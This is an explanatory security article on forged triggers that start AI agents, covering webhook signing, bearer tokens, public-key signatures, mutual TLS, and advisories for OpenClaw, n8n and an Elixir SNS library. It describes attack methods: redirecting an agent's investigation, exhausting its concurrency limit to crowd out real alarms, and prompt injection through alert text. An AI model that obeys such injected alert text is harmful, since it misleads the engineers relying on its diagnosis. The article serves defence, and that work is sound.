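# Spoofed triggers in automated AI pipelines, and how to authenticate the signals that start an agent's work

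## What is a trigger, and what does an attacker gain by forging one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, choosing a tool at each step, such as a log search, a database query or a file editor. In the simplest case, a person starts the agent by typing a request. Many companies now let other software start it. For example, an agent may start when a monitoring tool raises an alarm, a customer files a support ticket or a programmer proposes a change to a code repository, even though nobody asked for that particular run. A trigger is a message or event that starts an agent in this way.

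Triggers save time, especially at night. But when an alert starts the agent, whoever wrote the alert decides what the agent will look at, rather than an engineer typing a request. An attacker can exploit this with a spoofed trigger, a message faked to look as if it came from a legitimate source. The usual defence is authentication, in which the receiving system verifies where each message came from before starting the agent.

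### From an alarm to a finished investigation

AWS DevOps Agent, from Amazon's cloud division, investigates faults in software that a company runs in the cloud. AWS now markets it as AWS Ops Agent, though many of its guides keep the older name. It is a good example because AWS has published most of the path an alert takes. An alarm, a ticket or any other source the customer connects can start the agent, and it begins at once without human prompting, as InfoQ (2026) reported.

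Suppose a web application begins to fail, and a measurement in CloudWatch, the AWS monitoring service, crosses its threshold and sets off an alarm. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes what happens next. The alarm sends a notification to Amazon SNS, which passes messages to subscribers. SNS then runs a small program on AWS Lambda, a service that runs code on demand. The program fetches the agent's web address and a signing secret from a protected store, signs the details of the alarm, and sends them to that address.

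This last hop is a webhook, an HTTP request that one system sends to another's address when an event occurs. Browsers use HTTP to fetch pages and submit forms, and a webhook works much like a form that one program submits to another. The content of the form is called the payload. The ingestion point is the address together with the code behind it that decides whether to start the agent. If the address is open to the internet, anyone who learns it can send it a request, so the ingestion point has to distinguish the monitoring tool's requests from everyone else's.

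AWS's *Invoking DevOps Agent through Webhook* describes how the service handles an incoming message. The ingestion point first checks a credential, which is either a signature or a bearer token (a secret string that authorises anyone who holds it), depending on the connected tool. If the check fails, the sender usually gets an error code in the 400s. A code of 200 means only that the message has been authenticated and queued for processing. The service discards duplicates, so each new incident needs its own identifier and a current timestamp.

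Triage comes next and takes seconds. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, the agent compares the new incident with active investigations, typically over the previous 20 minutes, and looks for shared components, the same region and close timing. It then either opens a new investigation or links the incident to an active one. If it links them, the active investigation receives a "steering message" with the new incident's details and the reasons for the match. An operator can undo the link.

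AWS illustrates the investigation in *How AWS DevOps Agent uses multi-agent reasoning to find root causes* with an online store whose checkout slows down at peak hours. The agent considers three possible causes, which are a configuration change 20 minutes before the trouble, a slow payment gateway, and a database running out of connections. It rules out the configuration change, which affected only the level of detail in the logs, and the gateway, which slowed down after the checkout did. The database connection pool is at 94% of capacity, and its usage rose exactly when the trouble began, so the agent names it as the root cause and writes a repair plan. The agent can open tickets and support cases, but a person has to carry out the repair. In a second AWS walk-through, *Building an end-to-end agentic SRE using AWS DevOps Agent*, the agent posts its findings to a Slack channel, where the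 on-call engineer can read them in the morning.

### What the payload decides

The agent first reads the payload to learn which resources show symptoms, which period matters and what the operator already knows. It then follows a map of the system from those resources to whatever they depend on and whatever depends on them, and filters the logs it collects accordingly. The payload therefore determines where the search starts. The table lists the fields in AWS's published formats. Its right-hand column combines AWS's account of the stages with inference from what each field holds.

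| Field | What the sender puts there | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| title, description | Free text about what went wrong | The symptoms that the agent sets out to explain |
| affectedResources, service | Names of the failing components | Where the search starts and which logs the agent pulls |
| timestamp | When the incident happened | The period under examination, and whether the message counts as a duplicate |
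| priority or severity | A level such as critical, high or low | How urgent the incident looks to the agent and to its readers |
| incidentId | A unique label | Whether the message counts as new |
| action | Created, updated, closed or resolved | Whether the message opens an incident or changes an old one |
| data | The original event, in any form | Further detail for the model to read |

The sender supplies all of this text. A payload that lists the search index as the failing component looks the same whether the index is down or working. The agent can recover from a bad starting point, as it did when it discarded two plausible suspects in the checkout case, but it loses time and may never find evidence far from where it started.

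Other products accept a less structured payload. Anthropic lets users of its coding agent, Claude Code, save a prompt as a "scheduled task" and start it from outside with a bearer token and one field of free text. The service wraps that text in a block that labels it as untrusted data, and Claude has instructions not to obey commands inside the block unless the saved prompt allows it. This precaution is sensible but limited, because a task that triages alerts is useless unless its saved prompt tells Claude to investigate the alert in the block. Whoever writes the text can therefore choose what Claude investigates.

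### What a forger gains

Suppose a small online shop has three services: payments, search and the public website. Each service has its own monitor, which can send a trigger that starts an investigating agent. What would an attacker gain by getting a false message accepted as one of these triggers?

Few experiments address this question, so most of the answer comes from reasoning about documented designs. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run networks and IT systems, finds one direct test of an operations agent against manipulated telemetry, the logs, metrics and traces that systems record about themselves. Much of the other evidence it reviews comes from tool-using agents in general.

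The most obvious gain from forging a trigger is choosing what the agent investigates. An attacker who is copying card numbers from the payments system can report that product search returns empty pages, which sends the agent to examine the search index. The attacker may also want the agent to examine sensitive data. AWS warns that its agent does not filter personal information out of the summaries it writes. If those summaries go to a chat channel, a false alert about payments could expose customer details to people who can't access the payment logs. This would be more useful to an employee with a grudge than to an outsider, who sees only the reply from the ingestion point.

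The forger also chooses when the agent runs, because it starts when the message arrives. That can be three in the morning or ten minutes before the real intrusion. The timestamp in the payload helps set the period the agent examines, so an alert dated yesterday can send it to yesterday's logs.

An attacker who controls the subject and timing of false alerts can create a diversion. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default limit of three simultaneous investigations per Agent Space, the container that holds one team's agent and its permissions. The attacker can fill all three places with false alerts about search and the website, provided they differ enough that triage does not merge them. If the payments monitor then sends a real alarm, its investigation cannot run at the same time as the others unless the shop has asked AWS for a higher limit.

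An attacker can also interfere more subtly, through triage. A false alert that resembles a real incident may get linked to it, and its details then reach the running investigation as a steering message. If the false alert arrives first, the real one could be attached to it instead. If the agent treats "resolved" as meaning that an incident is over, a forger could also try to call off a real investigation. The attacker only needs to send plausible messages and doesn't have to compromise the agent. The NetOps survey lists delay of a correct repair, through wrong triage or repeated refusals, among the more common failures of such systems. During that delay, a shop whose card data is being stolen keeps losing it.

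The financial damage matters less, at least at AWS's prices. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that run continuously, includes burning the victim's compute or budget among the attacker's goals in its threat model. AWS charges $0.0083 per second of agent work, so an eight-minute investigation costs just under $4 if it accrues one agent-second per second of clock time. On the same assumption, an attacker who kept all three places busy around the clock would need about 540 such investigations a day, which would cost the shop roughly $2,150 a day. AWS bills log searches and trace retrievals separately. A small shop would feel that expense within a week, but the concurrency limit caps it. The same limit makes it easy to crowd out the payments alarm.

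False or worthless triggers can use up capacity that genuine ones need, which can do more harm than the bill. According to AWS's webhook guide as of February 2026, AWS immediately cancels new investigations once an account reaches its monthly limit. Anthropic counts a scheduled task's runs against the task owner's subscription. Once the subscription's allowance runs out, Anthropic rejects further runs until the usage window resets, unless the organisation has turned on paid overage. It also drops repository events above an hourly cap.

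Finally, the forger can put text in front of a language model. The description field can hold a paragraph of text, including instructions as well as symptoms. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an agent follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. How much an injection can achieve depends on what the agent is allowed to do. AWS's own tools for its agent cannot alter a customer's systems, so a successful injection there mostly corrupts a diagnosis, though a wrong repair plan is dangerous if a tired engineer follows it. A Claude Code task, by contrast, can run shell commands and open a pull request (a proposed change to the code) under its owner's name.

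### Three questions to ask of any trigger

To keep forgers out, a receiver has to check who sent each message, whether it is intact and fresh, and whether what it reports is true and not caused by the attacker. A valid signature does not establish all of this, though it is easy to assume it does.

When a message is labeled as coming from the payments monitor, the pipeline needs to verify who sent it, nearly always by checking that the sender has a secret. This check proves only that the sender had the secret, so an attacker who has copied it can pass too.

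The receiver needs to know whether a message is intact and fresh. Someone who intercepts a real alert might change "search" to "payments" and send it on. Or they might resend last Tuesday's alert today without changing it, which is called a replay. A replayed message has a genuine author and contents, but the event it describes is over. A receiver can catch a replay only by checking the message's age or keeping a record of the messages it has already accepted.

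A trigger can accurately report an event that an attacker caused, which makes it an attacker-caused trigger. Suppose an attacker sends the shop's website ten thousand malformed requests. The error rate climbs, and the website's monitor promptly sends an accurate alert with a valid signature. Checking the alert's sender and freshness won't reveal the problem, because both are genuine.

The attacker may even have written some of the trigger's text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on using agents to investigate intrusions, assumes that an attacker can write text that appears verbatim in the logs, because visitors choose the file names they request and the string that identifies their browser.

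Support tickets pose the same problem without any technical trick. *Automating Incident Investigation with AWS DevOps Agent and Salesforce MCP Server* (Manton, Belmont, Sharma and Duran) describes a setup in which a customer's complaint starts the agent automatically. When the customer opens a case, Salesforce, the customer-service platform, calls the agent's webhook with the account, the description and the timing. In the paper's example the complaint is honest, and the agent traces the outage to a server that somebody had shut down. But the subject and wording of the complaint came from outside the company. AWS makes companies that use the agent responsible for limiting access to the systems that feed it to trusted users, and it names tickets among those inputs. A public support desk accepts tickets from strangers, so it is hard to see how it could comply.

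### Key pairs and certificates

A sender can prove that a message came from them by using a pair of cryptographic keys, which are two long numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message, the owner runs a calculation on the message and the private key, which produces a short string called the signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message, and the test fails if even one letter of the message has changed. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one, so a receiver can check signatures without being able to make them.

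A public key doesn't show who owns it, so the shop still needs to know that the key belongs to its payments monitor. A certificate is a file that links a key to its owner. It contains a name, a public key and an expiry date, and is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation or internal service that the receiver already trusts. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the receiver also makes the other side sign something new to prove that it holds the matching private key.

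Browsers run this check whenever an address begins with "https". Normally only the website presents a certificate, not the visitor. Ordinary webhooks work the same way, so the monitor can verify that it has reached the real ingestion point, but the ingestion point can't verify who is calling. Webhook signing fills that gap, usually with a shared secret, which is simpler than a key pair. HMAC, for example, is a code that sender and receiver both compute from the message and the same secret. AWS's guide confusingly refers to an "HMAC key pair", although there is no public key. An attacker who copies the secret from either the monitor or the ingestion point can forge an alert.

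## How does webhook signing work, and how does it fail?

HMAC is the usual way to sign a webhook, though it is older than webhooks. *HMAC* (Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti, 1997), an internet specification also known as RFC 2104, describes how to authenticate messages with existing hash functions.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the function that the webhook schemes below use for HMAC, always produces 256 bits, whether the input is one word or a whole book. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen result. A plain hash can't authenticate an alert, because an attacker who alters the alert can simply hash the new version. HMAC therefore mixes a secret into the calculation:

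HMAC(K, text) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ text ) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K | The secret that sender and receiver share, filled up with zeros to B bytes. A secret longer than B bytes goes through H first |
| text | The message to sign |
| H | The hash function, here SHA-256 |
| B | The size of the blocks in which H reads its input, 64 bytes for SHA-256 |
| ipad | The byte 00110110, repeated B times |
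| opad | The byte 01011100, repeated B times |
| ⊕ | XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree |
| ‖ | Joining two strings, the second directly after the first |

Suppose the secret begins with the letter J, which a computer stores as 01001010. XOR with ipad turns that byte into 01111100, and XOR with opad turns it into 00010110. Repeating this for every byte of the secret produces two different strings. The sender puts the first string in front of the message and hashes the result. It then puts the second string in front of that hash and hashes again, and the output is the signature.

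The second hash stops an attacker from extending a signed alert. SHA-256 processes its input block by block, and its output is its state after the last block. If the signature were a single hash of the secret followed by the message, an attacker who saw a signed alert could continue from that state, add text and get a valid signature for the longer alert without learning the secret. The second hash hides the first hash's output, so the attacker has no state to continue from.

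A 256-bit code has 2^256 possible values, or about 1.2 × 10^77. An attacker who sent a billion guesses a second for a year would have roughly a 3 in 10^61 chance of hitting the right one. Cleverer attacks are no more practical. The best one that Krawczyk and colleagues knew of, against a 128-bit hash, needs the correct codes for about 2^64 messages under the same secret. They estimated that processing that many messages would take 250,000 years on a one-gigabit-per-second link.

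All this assumes a random secret. If the secret is a short word, an attacker who captures one signed alert can test guesses on their own computer without contacting the receiver. One of the specification's test examples uses the four-letter secret "Jefe". There are about 4.3 billion four-byte secrets, and a machine that tests a billion a second can try them all in under five seconds. Krawczyk and colleagues ask for a random secret at least as long as the hash output, which is 32 bytes for SHA-256. Standard Webhooks, an open specification that several vendors follow, uses 32-byte secrets, according to Postel, one of its implementations. Standard Webhooks secrets begin with "whsec_", which helps leak scanners recognise any that are pasted into code.

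### Signing an alert from the payments monitor

At 03:12 the shop's payments monitor notices that card payments are failing. It writes an alert in JSON, a text format made of named fields, and signs it in the way that AWS DevOps Agent expects. The string it signs is the current time, a colon and the body of the alert, shortened here:

```
2026-10-07T03:12:05.000Z:{"incidentId":"pay-417","title":"Card payments failing","affectedResources":["payments-db"]}
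```

The monitor computes the HMAC of this string and sends the body to the ingestion point, with the time and the signature in two headers, which are labelled lines before the body of an HTTP request. The secret is not sent, because the ingestion point has its own copy. The ingestion point joins the time and the body with a colon, computes the HMAC again and compares the result with the signature in the header. If the two match, somebody who holds the secret signed exactly this text.

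Suppose an attacker has taken over a proxy, a machine that relays requests between the monitor and the ingestion point. The attacker changes "payments-db" to "search-index" so that the agent will look at the wrong service. The ingestion point computes its code over the altered string and gets a different result from the one in the header, so it rejects the request. The attacker can't work out a matching signature without the secret. Changing the time fails for the same reason.

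According to the text of AWS's guide, the signature comes from signing the request body, but the guide's JavaScript and shell examples sign the timestamp, a colon and the body. A developer who followed the text would presumably see every alert rejected, so it is better to copy the examples.

### What the receiver does, in order

The receiver has to take several steps before it starts the agent, and most of them stop a different attack.

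The receiver first keeps the body byte for byte as it arrived and computes the code over that. *Verify signatures*, a guide from Zapier, a company that connects web applications, warns against parsing the JSON and writing it out again before the check, because the rewritten text may differ, for example in its spacing, and then even a genuine alert fails.

Rewriting the body before checking the signature can also make a receiver accept a tampered message. Suppose the attacker on the proxy inserts a second affectedResources field, naming the search index, in front of the real one. Many JSON parsers keep only the last field with a given name, so a receiver that parses and rewrites the body would drop the inserted field, reproduce the original text and accept the signature. If it then gave the agent the body as it arrived, the language model would receive both fields. An older version of GitHub's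 guide contains sample code that rewrites the body before checking it, but doesn't show what the receiver does with the body afterwards.

Next the receiver checks the timestamp and rejects the message if it is too old. HookSniff's *Webhook Signature Verification*, from a small vendor, sets the limit at five minutes. The check stops an attacker from resending last Tuesday's payments alert today. Changing the timestamp doesn't help the attacker, because it is part of the signed string and the signature would no longer match. A very short limit would reject genuine messages when the network is slow or the two machines' clocks disagree. AWS's guide doesn't give a maximum age for messages to its agent.

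The receiver then compares the two codes, which should take equally long whether or not they match. An ordinary comparison stops at the first byte that differs, so a guess whose first byte is right takes very slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure that difference can find the code one byte at a time, in at most 256 guesses for each of 32 bytes, or 8,192 in all, instead of 2^256. In practice the attacker has to repeat each guess many times to average out network delays, and must finish before the timestamp expires, so the attack is hard to carry out over the internet. Preventing it takes little work, however. GitHub's sample code uses a ready-made function, timingSafeEqual, that always compares every byte.

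An attacker can still resend a captured alert during the few minutes its timestamp is valid. To stop this, the receiver records the identifier of each message it accepts and ignores any repeat. It should record an identifier only after verifying the signature. Otherwise, an attacker who can predict identifiers could send an unsigned message with the identifier "pay-418", and the receiver would discard the real "pay-418" alert as a duplicate. The receiver also has to look up and record the identifier in a single operation, or two copies that arrive at the same moment may both be accepted.

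It is sensible for the receiver to keep identifiers for at least as long as the sender goes on retrying. Preventing replays only requires keeping an identifier while its timestamp is valid, but senders also retry when they get no answer. Skovik's *Receiving webhooks*, another guide to the Standard Webhooks format, explains that a retry keeps its identifier and gets a new timestamp. Suppose the ingestion point accepts an alert but its reply gets lost, and the monitor tries again an hour later. The second copy has a valid timestamp and a correct signature, so if the receiver has already deleted the identifier, it starts a second investigation of the same incident.

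The receiver should parse the alert and start the agent only after the signature check passes. Code that unpacks and interprets outside data often contains mistakes, and strangers can exploit them if that code runs before the check. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/N8n package*, a list of flaws in the workflow tool n8n, includes a case in which anyone could send a small compressed file to a public webhook whose workflow unpacked it. The contents filled the machine's memory and stopped every workflow on that installation. Checking the signature before unpacking the file would have kept out everyone without the secret. The receiver has to read the whole body to check the signature, so it must enforce a size limit before everything else to reject huge bodies from strangers.

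### What the signature covers

Schemes that use the same HMAC calculation differ in what they sign. AWS DevOps Agent signs the timestamp and the body. Standard Webhooks joins the message's identifier, its timestamp and the raw body with full stops and signs the result. GitHub's sample code signs only the body.

The first two give much the same protection. AWS's scheme puts the identifier in the body, so the signature covers it, but the receiver has to parse the body before it can check for repeats. That is safe as long as the receiver has already verified the signature. Standard Webhooks puts the identifier in a header, where the receiver can read it without parsing the JSON.

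If a signature covers only the body, an attacker who captures a delivery can resend it, and the receiver will accept it until the secret changes. Adding a timestamp or an identifier in a header doesn't help, because the signature doesn't cover the headers and the attacker can write new ones. The receiver has to check something inside the body, such as the event's time or number. If the body contains nothing suitable, the receiver can store the signatures it has already accepted and reject repeats, since the same body always produces the same signature under the same secret. It then has to keep them until the secret changes, and it will also reject a genuine second alert with identical text, such as "search is down" from a monitor that doesn't include the time.

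None of these schemes signs the message's destination address. If the shop used the same secret for two agents' ingestion points, an attacker could take an alert meant for one agent and send it to the other, where the signature would still be valid. Using a separate secret for each ingestion point prevents this.

### Bearer tokens

A bearer token is simpler than a signature because the sender puts the same string in a header of every request. The token is not computed from the message, so it is not tied to the body or the time. The attacker on the proxy could replace "payments-db" with "search-index" without changing the token, and the ingestion point would accept the request.

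The difference between a signature and a bearer token matters most when somebody captures a request. HTTPS encrypts the request in transit, but the encryption ends wherever a machine has to read the contents, and companies often have proxies, logging tools and error trackers there. If one of them records a signed request, anyone who reads the record can resend that one alert, for a few minutes at most if the receiver does its checks. If it records a request with a bearer token, the reader can use the token to send any alert they like until somebody replaces the token. Adding a timestamp doesn't prevent this. AWS's JavaScript example for bearer tokens sends one in a header, but anyone who has the token can put any time there.

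Even so, bearer tokens are common. In its webhook guide as of February 2026, AWS used HMAC for Dynatrace and for webhooks that customers set up themselves, and bearer tokens for Splunk, Datadog, New Relic, ServiceNow and Slack. By August, AWS's *Webhook*, a technical reference, listed four kinds of authentication: HMAC, API keys and separate types for GitLab and PagerDuty. The choice depends on the tool that sends the alert, probably because many monitoring tools can add a fixed header to a request but can't compute a signature in AWS's format. An organization that wants signed alerts from such a tool can route them through a small program of its own that signs them and passes them on, much as the Lambda program does for CloudWatch alarms. But that program then becomes an ingestion point too, and needs a way to check what the tool sends it.

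Anthropic also uses bearer tokens for saved Claude Code tasks, which it calls routines. According to Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API*, each token works for only one routine and gives no access to account data. A routine accepts up to 30 starts an hour, each with up to 65,536 characters of text, about the length of a long magazine article. Someone who stole a token could therefore send Claude 30 false alerts an hour. The service doesn't recognise repeats, so if a legitimate monitor retries a request that had already succeeded, Claude starts the same job twice. A company can prevent this by sending alerts through its own program first, which records their identifiers and blocks repeats.

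Bearer tokens do have one advantage over HMAC, because the receiver only needs to recognise the token and can store a hash of it, as websites do with passwords. A thief who copies that hash can't turn it back into a long random token. With HMAC, the receiver can't store only a hash, because it needs the secret itself to compute the code.

### Signing with a private key

Public-key signatures, such as the widely used Ed25519, protect the message without requiring the receiver to store a signing secret. If a thief copies the receiver's settings file, the public key in it can only be used to check signatures. An HMAC secret from the same file would let the thief sign false alerts.

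Verifying signatures with a public key helps when an attacker copies data from a backup, a configuration file or a developer's laptop. It helps less when the attacker controls the ingestion point, because they can then switch off the check or start the agent without a trigger. Even then, the public key doesn't let them forge alerts to other ingestion points. If five ingestion points instead accept alerts from one monitor under a shared HMAC secret, an attacker who steals the secret from any of them can forge alerts to the other four.

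A private key also makes it easier to tell later who sent an alert. Both sides can compute an HMAC, so an HMAC-signed alert in the shop's records might have come from the monitor or from somebody with access to the ingestion point. With Ed25519, it can only have come from someone who holds the monitor's private key, which could matter if the suspect is an employee.

Support for Ed25519 is uneven, however. pkg.go.dev's *Standard Webhooks Implementation in Go* (2025) describes a library that complies fully with the specification and supports both HMAC ("v1") and Ed25519 ("v1a"). Postel also supports both but labels Ed25519 as its own extension. A team that wants to use Ed25519 should check that both the monitor and the ingestion point support it.

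A receiver that supports both methods should decide from its own settings which one each sender uses. If it chose the method from the label in the request and used whatever key it had on file for that sender, an attacker could compute an HMAC with the monitor's public key as the secret and label the message "v1". The receiver would do the same calculation with the same key and accept the forgery.

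RFC 9421, an internet standard from 2024, is a more general way to sign HTTP messages, with Ed25519, HMAC or several other methods. The sender chooses which parts of the request to sign and lists them in a header. Signing the address prevents an attacker from redirecting an alert to another ingestion point, and the sender can add a creation time, an expiry time and a single-use number to guard against replay. The signature covers the body only indirectly, through a header that contains the body's hash, so the receiver has to hash the body and compare the result with that header. If the receiver skips this check, an attacker can replace the body and the signature will still be valid.

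The table compares these methods, assuming that the receiver carries out its checks correctly.

| Method | Use of one captured request | Use of what the receiver stores |
|---|---|---|
| HMAC over timestamp and body, with or without a separate identifier | Resending it until the timestamp expires, unless the receiver remembers the identifier | Signing any message |
| HMAC over the body alone | Resending it until the secret changes, unless the receiver remembers it | Signing any message |
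| Bearer token | Sending any message until the token changes | None if the receiver stores only a hash; otherwise sending any message |
| Ed25519 over identifier, timestamp and body | Resending it until the timestamp expires, unless the receiver remembers the identifier | Checking signatures only |

### Receivers that don't check

In practice an attacker rarely needs to break any of this, because some receivers never check the signature at all.

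OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes messages from Telegram, Slack and other platforms. It quickly became popular in early 2026, and security researchers examined it closely. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) covers all 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. The paper sorts them by the part of the software at fault and by the attacker's technique, and compares the code before and after the repair for representative cases.

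By one count, ten advisories concern webhook authentication in OpenClaw's connections to Slack, Discord, Matrix, Twilio, Telnyx and others. OpenClaw accepted requests without checking a signature, often because it exempted requests that came from the same machine or through a trusted proxy. This exemption is convenient for a developer testing on a laptop. On a live system, however, a proxy often runs on the same machine and forwards requests from the internet, so they all look local and none is checked. In the Twilio connection, the exemption was an option that OpenClaw's documentation described as "less secure".

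The true number is probably higher than ten. Suwansathit and colleagues found the ten in a group of 35 advisories about incoming messages, which matches their count for February. Most of the other 25 concern allow-lists or leaks. The group had grown to 119 by mid-April, and their breakdown doesn't cover the later advisories.

The paper blames the design of the software more than the individual programmers. Different people wrote the connection to each platform, following its conventions, and OpenClaw had no shared code for verifying webhooks, so each programmer had to remember the check and get it right. The paper recommends a single verification interface with a common set of tests that every connection has to pass. It argues that this would have exposed the missing check for Telnyx, a wrongly skipped one for Telegram and the Twilio exception before release. That is a judgement about what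 would have happened, and the paper discusses the webhook cases only briefly, but the repairs support it. They needed no new cryptography, and the Twilio repair only deleted the lines that skipped the check.

n8n, an open-source tool for building automated workflows, had similar trouble. An n8n workflow can start with a trigger node, a ready-made component that receives events from one outside service, and can pass what it receives to an AI agent. Five advisories published between January and September 2026 describe n8n trigger nodes that accepted forged events. They concern four outside services, two of which appear twice:

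| Advisory | Trigger node | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| January | Stripe | n8n stored a signing secret but never used it to check requests |
| February | GitHub | No signature check |
| February | Zendesk | No signature check |
| June | Microsoft Agent 365 and Stripe | No validation of incoming requests |
| September | GitHub | n8n accepted unsigned requests if it had no secret on file |

In the first case, n8n created and saved a signing secret when a user set up the node for Stripe, a payment service. But it didn't use the secret to verify incoming requests, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-21894*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. Anyone who knew the webhook's address could report a payment that had never taken place. A user who looked at the settings would have had good reason to think that n8n was checking signatures.

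The February flaws were simpler. GitHub signs its deliveries if the receiver sets a secret, but n8n's GitHub node had no code to check the signatures, according to OSV's *n8n* (2026). GitLab's *n8n has Webhook Forgery on Zendesk Trigger Node* (2026) describes the same omission for Zendesk, a customer-support service that signs every webhook it sends. If a company used the Zendesk node to have an agent look into new support tickets, anyone who had the webhook address could have sent the agent a fake ticket with any text, under any customer's name.

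In June, MITRE's *n8n* (2026) reported missing validation in the Microsoft Agent 365 node and again named the Stripe node, which had been fixed in January. The record includes no reason for the second Stripe listing. The fix may have been incomplete, or a later change may have undone it.

By the time of the September case, n8n had added signature checks to its GitHub node, but they could still fail. When a user set up the node, n8n generated a secret and tried to create a webhook on GitHub. If a webhook for that address already existed, n8n used the existing one and discarded the new secret. According to Lutra Security's *n8n* (2026), a copy of the official record, the checking code then found no secret on file and accepted every delivery, which engineers call failing open. The safe design is to reject every delivery when the secret is missing. The user would then have noticed the problem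 at once, because the workflow would never have started.

The advisories for the GitHub node and the June record all give these flaws a severity score of 6.3 out of 10. One reason for the moderate score is that an attacker has to know the webhook's address, and NVD notes that the Stripe node's address contained a long, unguessable random identifier. The address in effect served as a weak bearer token, since other n8n users with access to the workflow could see it and addresses tend to end up in logs. An assessment in the June record by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation at that time. But the scores can't reflect what a particular workflow does with a forged event, and starting an agent that can run commands is much worse than adding a row to a spreadsheet.

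### Receivers that trust the message too much

A shared library of the kind Suwansathit and colleagues recommend prevents many of these omissions, but a mistake in it affects everyone who uses it. This happened with ex_aws_sns, a library that checks Amazon SNS messages for programs written in Elixir.

SNS, which carried the CloudWatch alarm in the earlier example, can also send messages to any web address. It signs them with a private key, and each message includes the address of the certificate that contains the matching public key. The receiver downloads the certificate and uses it to check the signature. This lets Amazon change its keys without telling every receiver, but it is safe only if the receiver verifies that the certificate comes from Amazon.

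The Elixir library instead fetched the certificate from whatever address the message gave, according to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation (EEF), which publishes advisories for software in this family of languages. An attacker could generate a key pair, put a certificate for it on their own website, write a false alert that gave the certificate's address, and sign the alert with their own private key. The library would download the attacker's certificate, find that the signature matched, and report the message as genuine. EEF lists versions from 2.0.0 up to the fix in 2.3.5 as affected, while NVD's *CVE-2026-47074* starts at 2.0.1.

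AWS tells receivers of SNS messages to reject any certificate URL outside AWS's own domains, download the certificate over HTTPS, confirm that it was issued to Amazon SNS, and verify its chain of trust. Messages come in two signature versions, and AWS recommends the newer one, which uses SHA-256 instead of the weaker SHA-1.

A receiver that does all this also needs to check which SNS topic, or named message channel, a message came from. Anyone with an AWS account can create a topic, and Amazon will sign whatever they publish there. An attacker could publish a false payments alert on their own topic, have SNS deliver it to a server they control, and forward it to the shop's ingestion point. Amazon's signature would be valid, since it shows only that the message passed through SNS. The signature also covers the topic's name, so the shop can check the name to tell the false alert from a real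 one. AWS advises receivers to reject messages from any topic they don't expect.

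## What does mutual TLS add to a signature?

An ingestion point on the internet has to accept connections from strangers and read the whole body of each request before it can check a signature. Mutual TLS can turn strangers away sooner, because both the sender and the ingestion point have to present certificates. TLS, or Transport Layer Security, is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. In TLS, the client is the side that opens the connection, and the server is the other side. The sender of a webhook is the client, so the shop's payments monitor would need a client certificate.

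### The handshake, step by step

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, a short exchange that sets up encryption keys and establishes who is on each side. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, defines the current version. That document, RFC 9846, replaced RFC 8446 in July 2026 with minor corrections and kept the version number. If the shop's ingestion point asks for client certificates, the handshake goes like this:

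1. The payments monitor sends a random number and its half of a key exchange.
2. The ingestion point replies with its own random number and its own half. Both sides can now compute the same encryption keys, which an eavesdropper who saw both halves can't do. They encrypt everything from here on.
3. The ingestion point asks for a certificate. Ordinary websites leave this step out.
4. The ingestion point sends its own certificate, a signature made with its private key, and a closing code, which is an HMAC over the handshake so far.
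5. The monitor checks all three, then sends its own certificate, signature and closing code.
6. The monitor sends the alert. The ingestion point reads it only after the monitor's certificate, signature and closing code have passed.

The monitor's signature in step 5 covers this string, where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings:

```
64 spaces ‖ "TLS 1.3, client CertificateVerify" ‖ a zero byte ‖ H(all handshake messages so far)
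```

The hash includes both random numbers and both halves of the key exchange, so the signature is valid only for this connection. If an attacker presented it on a new connection, the signature would fail because the ingestion point would have chosen a new random number. The label in quotation marks prevents an attacker from taking a signature that a machine made as a server and presenting it as a client's.

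The ingestion point needs only this signature and the public key in the certificate, so the private key never leaves the monitor.

TLS 1.3 also has a faster mode, 0-RTT, in which a returning client sends data in its very first message. The server hasn't yet contributed a new random number, so an attacker can capture the data and replay it on another connection. Rescorla warns that the risk matters especially when the receiver relies on a client certificate to authenticate the data. An ingestion point for alerts gains little from the saved milliseconds and should leave this mode off.

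### What the receiver has to check

The handshake proves that the monitor holds the private key that matches its certificate. It doesn't show that the certificate is any good. Rescorla's specification leaves most of that to other documents, and the receiver has to make four checks:

| Check | What the receiver asks | Who gets in if it skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Did an authority I trust sign this certificate, directly or through intermediate certificates? | Anyone who makes their own certificate with the monitor's name on it |
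| Validity | Is today between its start and expiry dates, and has the authority not revoked it? | Someone who finds a retired key in an old backup |
| Name | Does it name the payments monitor? | Anyone with another certificate from the same authority |
| Permitted use | Does it allow its holder to authenticate as a client? | Someone who stole a web server's key, if the name also passes |

Revoking a certificate may not shut its holder out at once. After a full handshake, the server can give the client a ticket that lets it reconnect for up to seven days without presenting the certificate again. Rescorla recommends that servers limit how long they keep renewing these sessions, partly because the certificate may be revoked in the meantime.

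A server can also ask for a certificate without requiring one. If the client sends none, or sends one from an unknown authority, TLS 1.3 allows the server to continue the connection and treat the client as unauthenticated. Some websites use this, for example, to offer a password login instead. But if the shop's ingestion point continues the connection and starts the agent, it fails open just as n8n's GitHub node did. The administrator has to choose the setting that requires a certificate and test it by connecting without one.

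### Where the connection ends

Mutual TLS authenticates a connection, so it doesn't protect an alert after the alert leaves that connection. Suppose the ingestion point puts accepted alerts into a queue, and a second program takes them out and starts the agent. The queue holds only text, so an attacker who can write to it can add a false alert that looks the same as a real one. If the queue keeps each alert's signature and timestamp, the second program can verify the signature again. Only the ingestion point should check the message's age, because the second program would reject genuine alerts that had waited too long in the queue.

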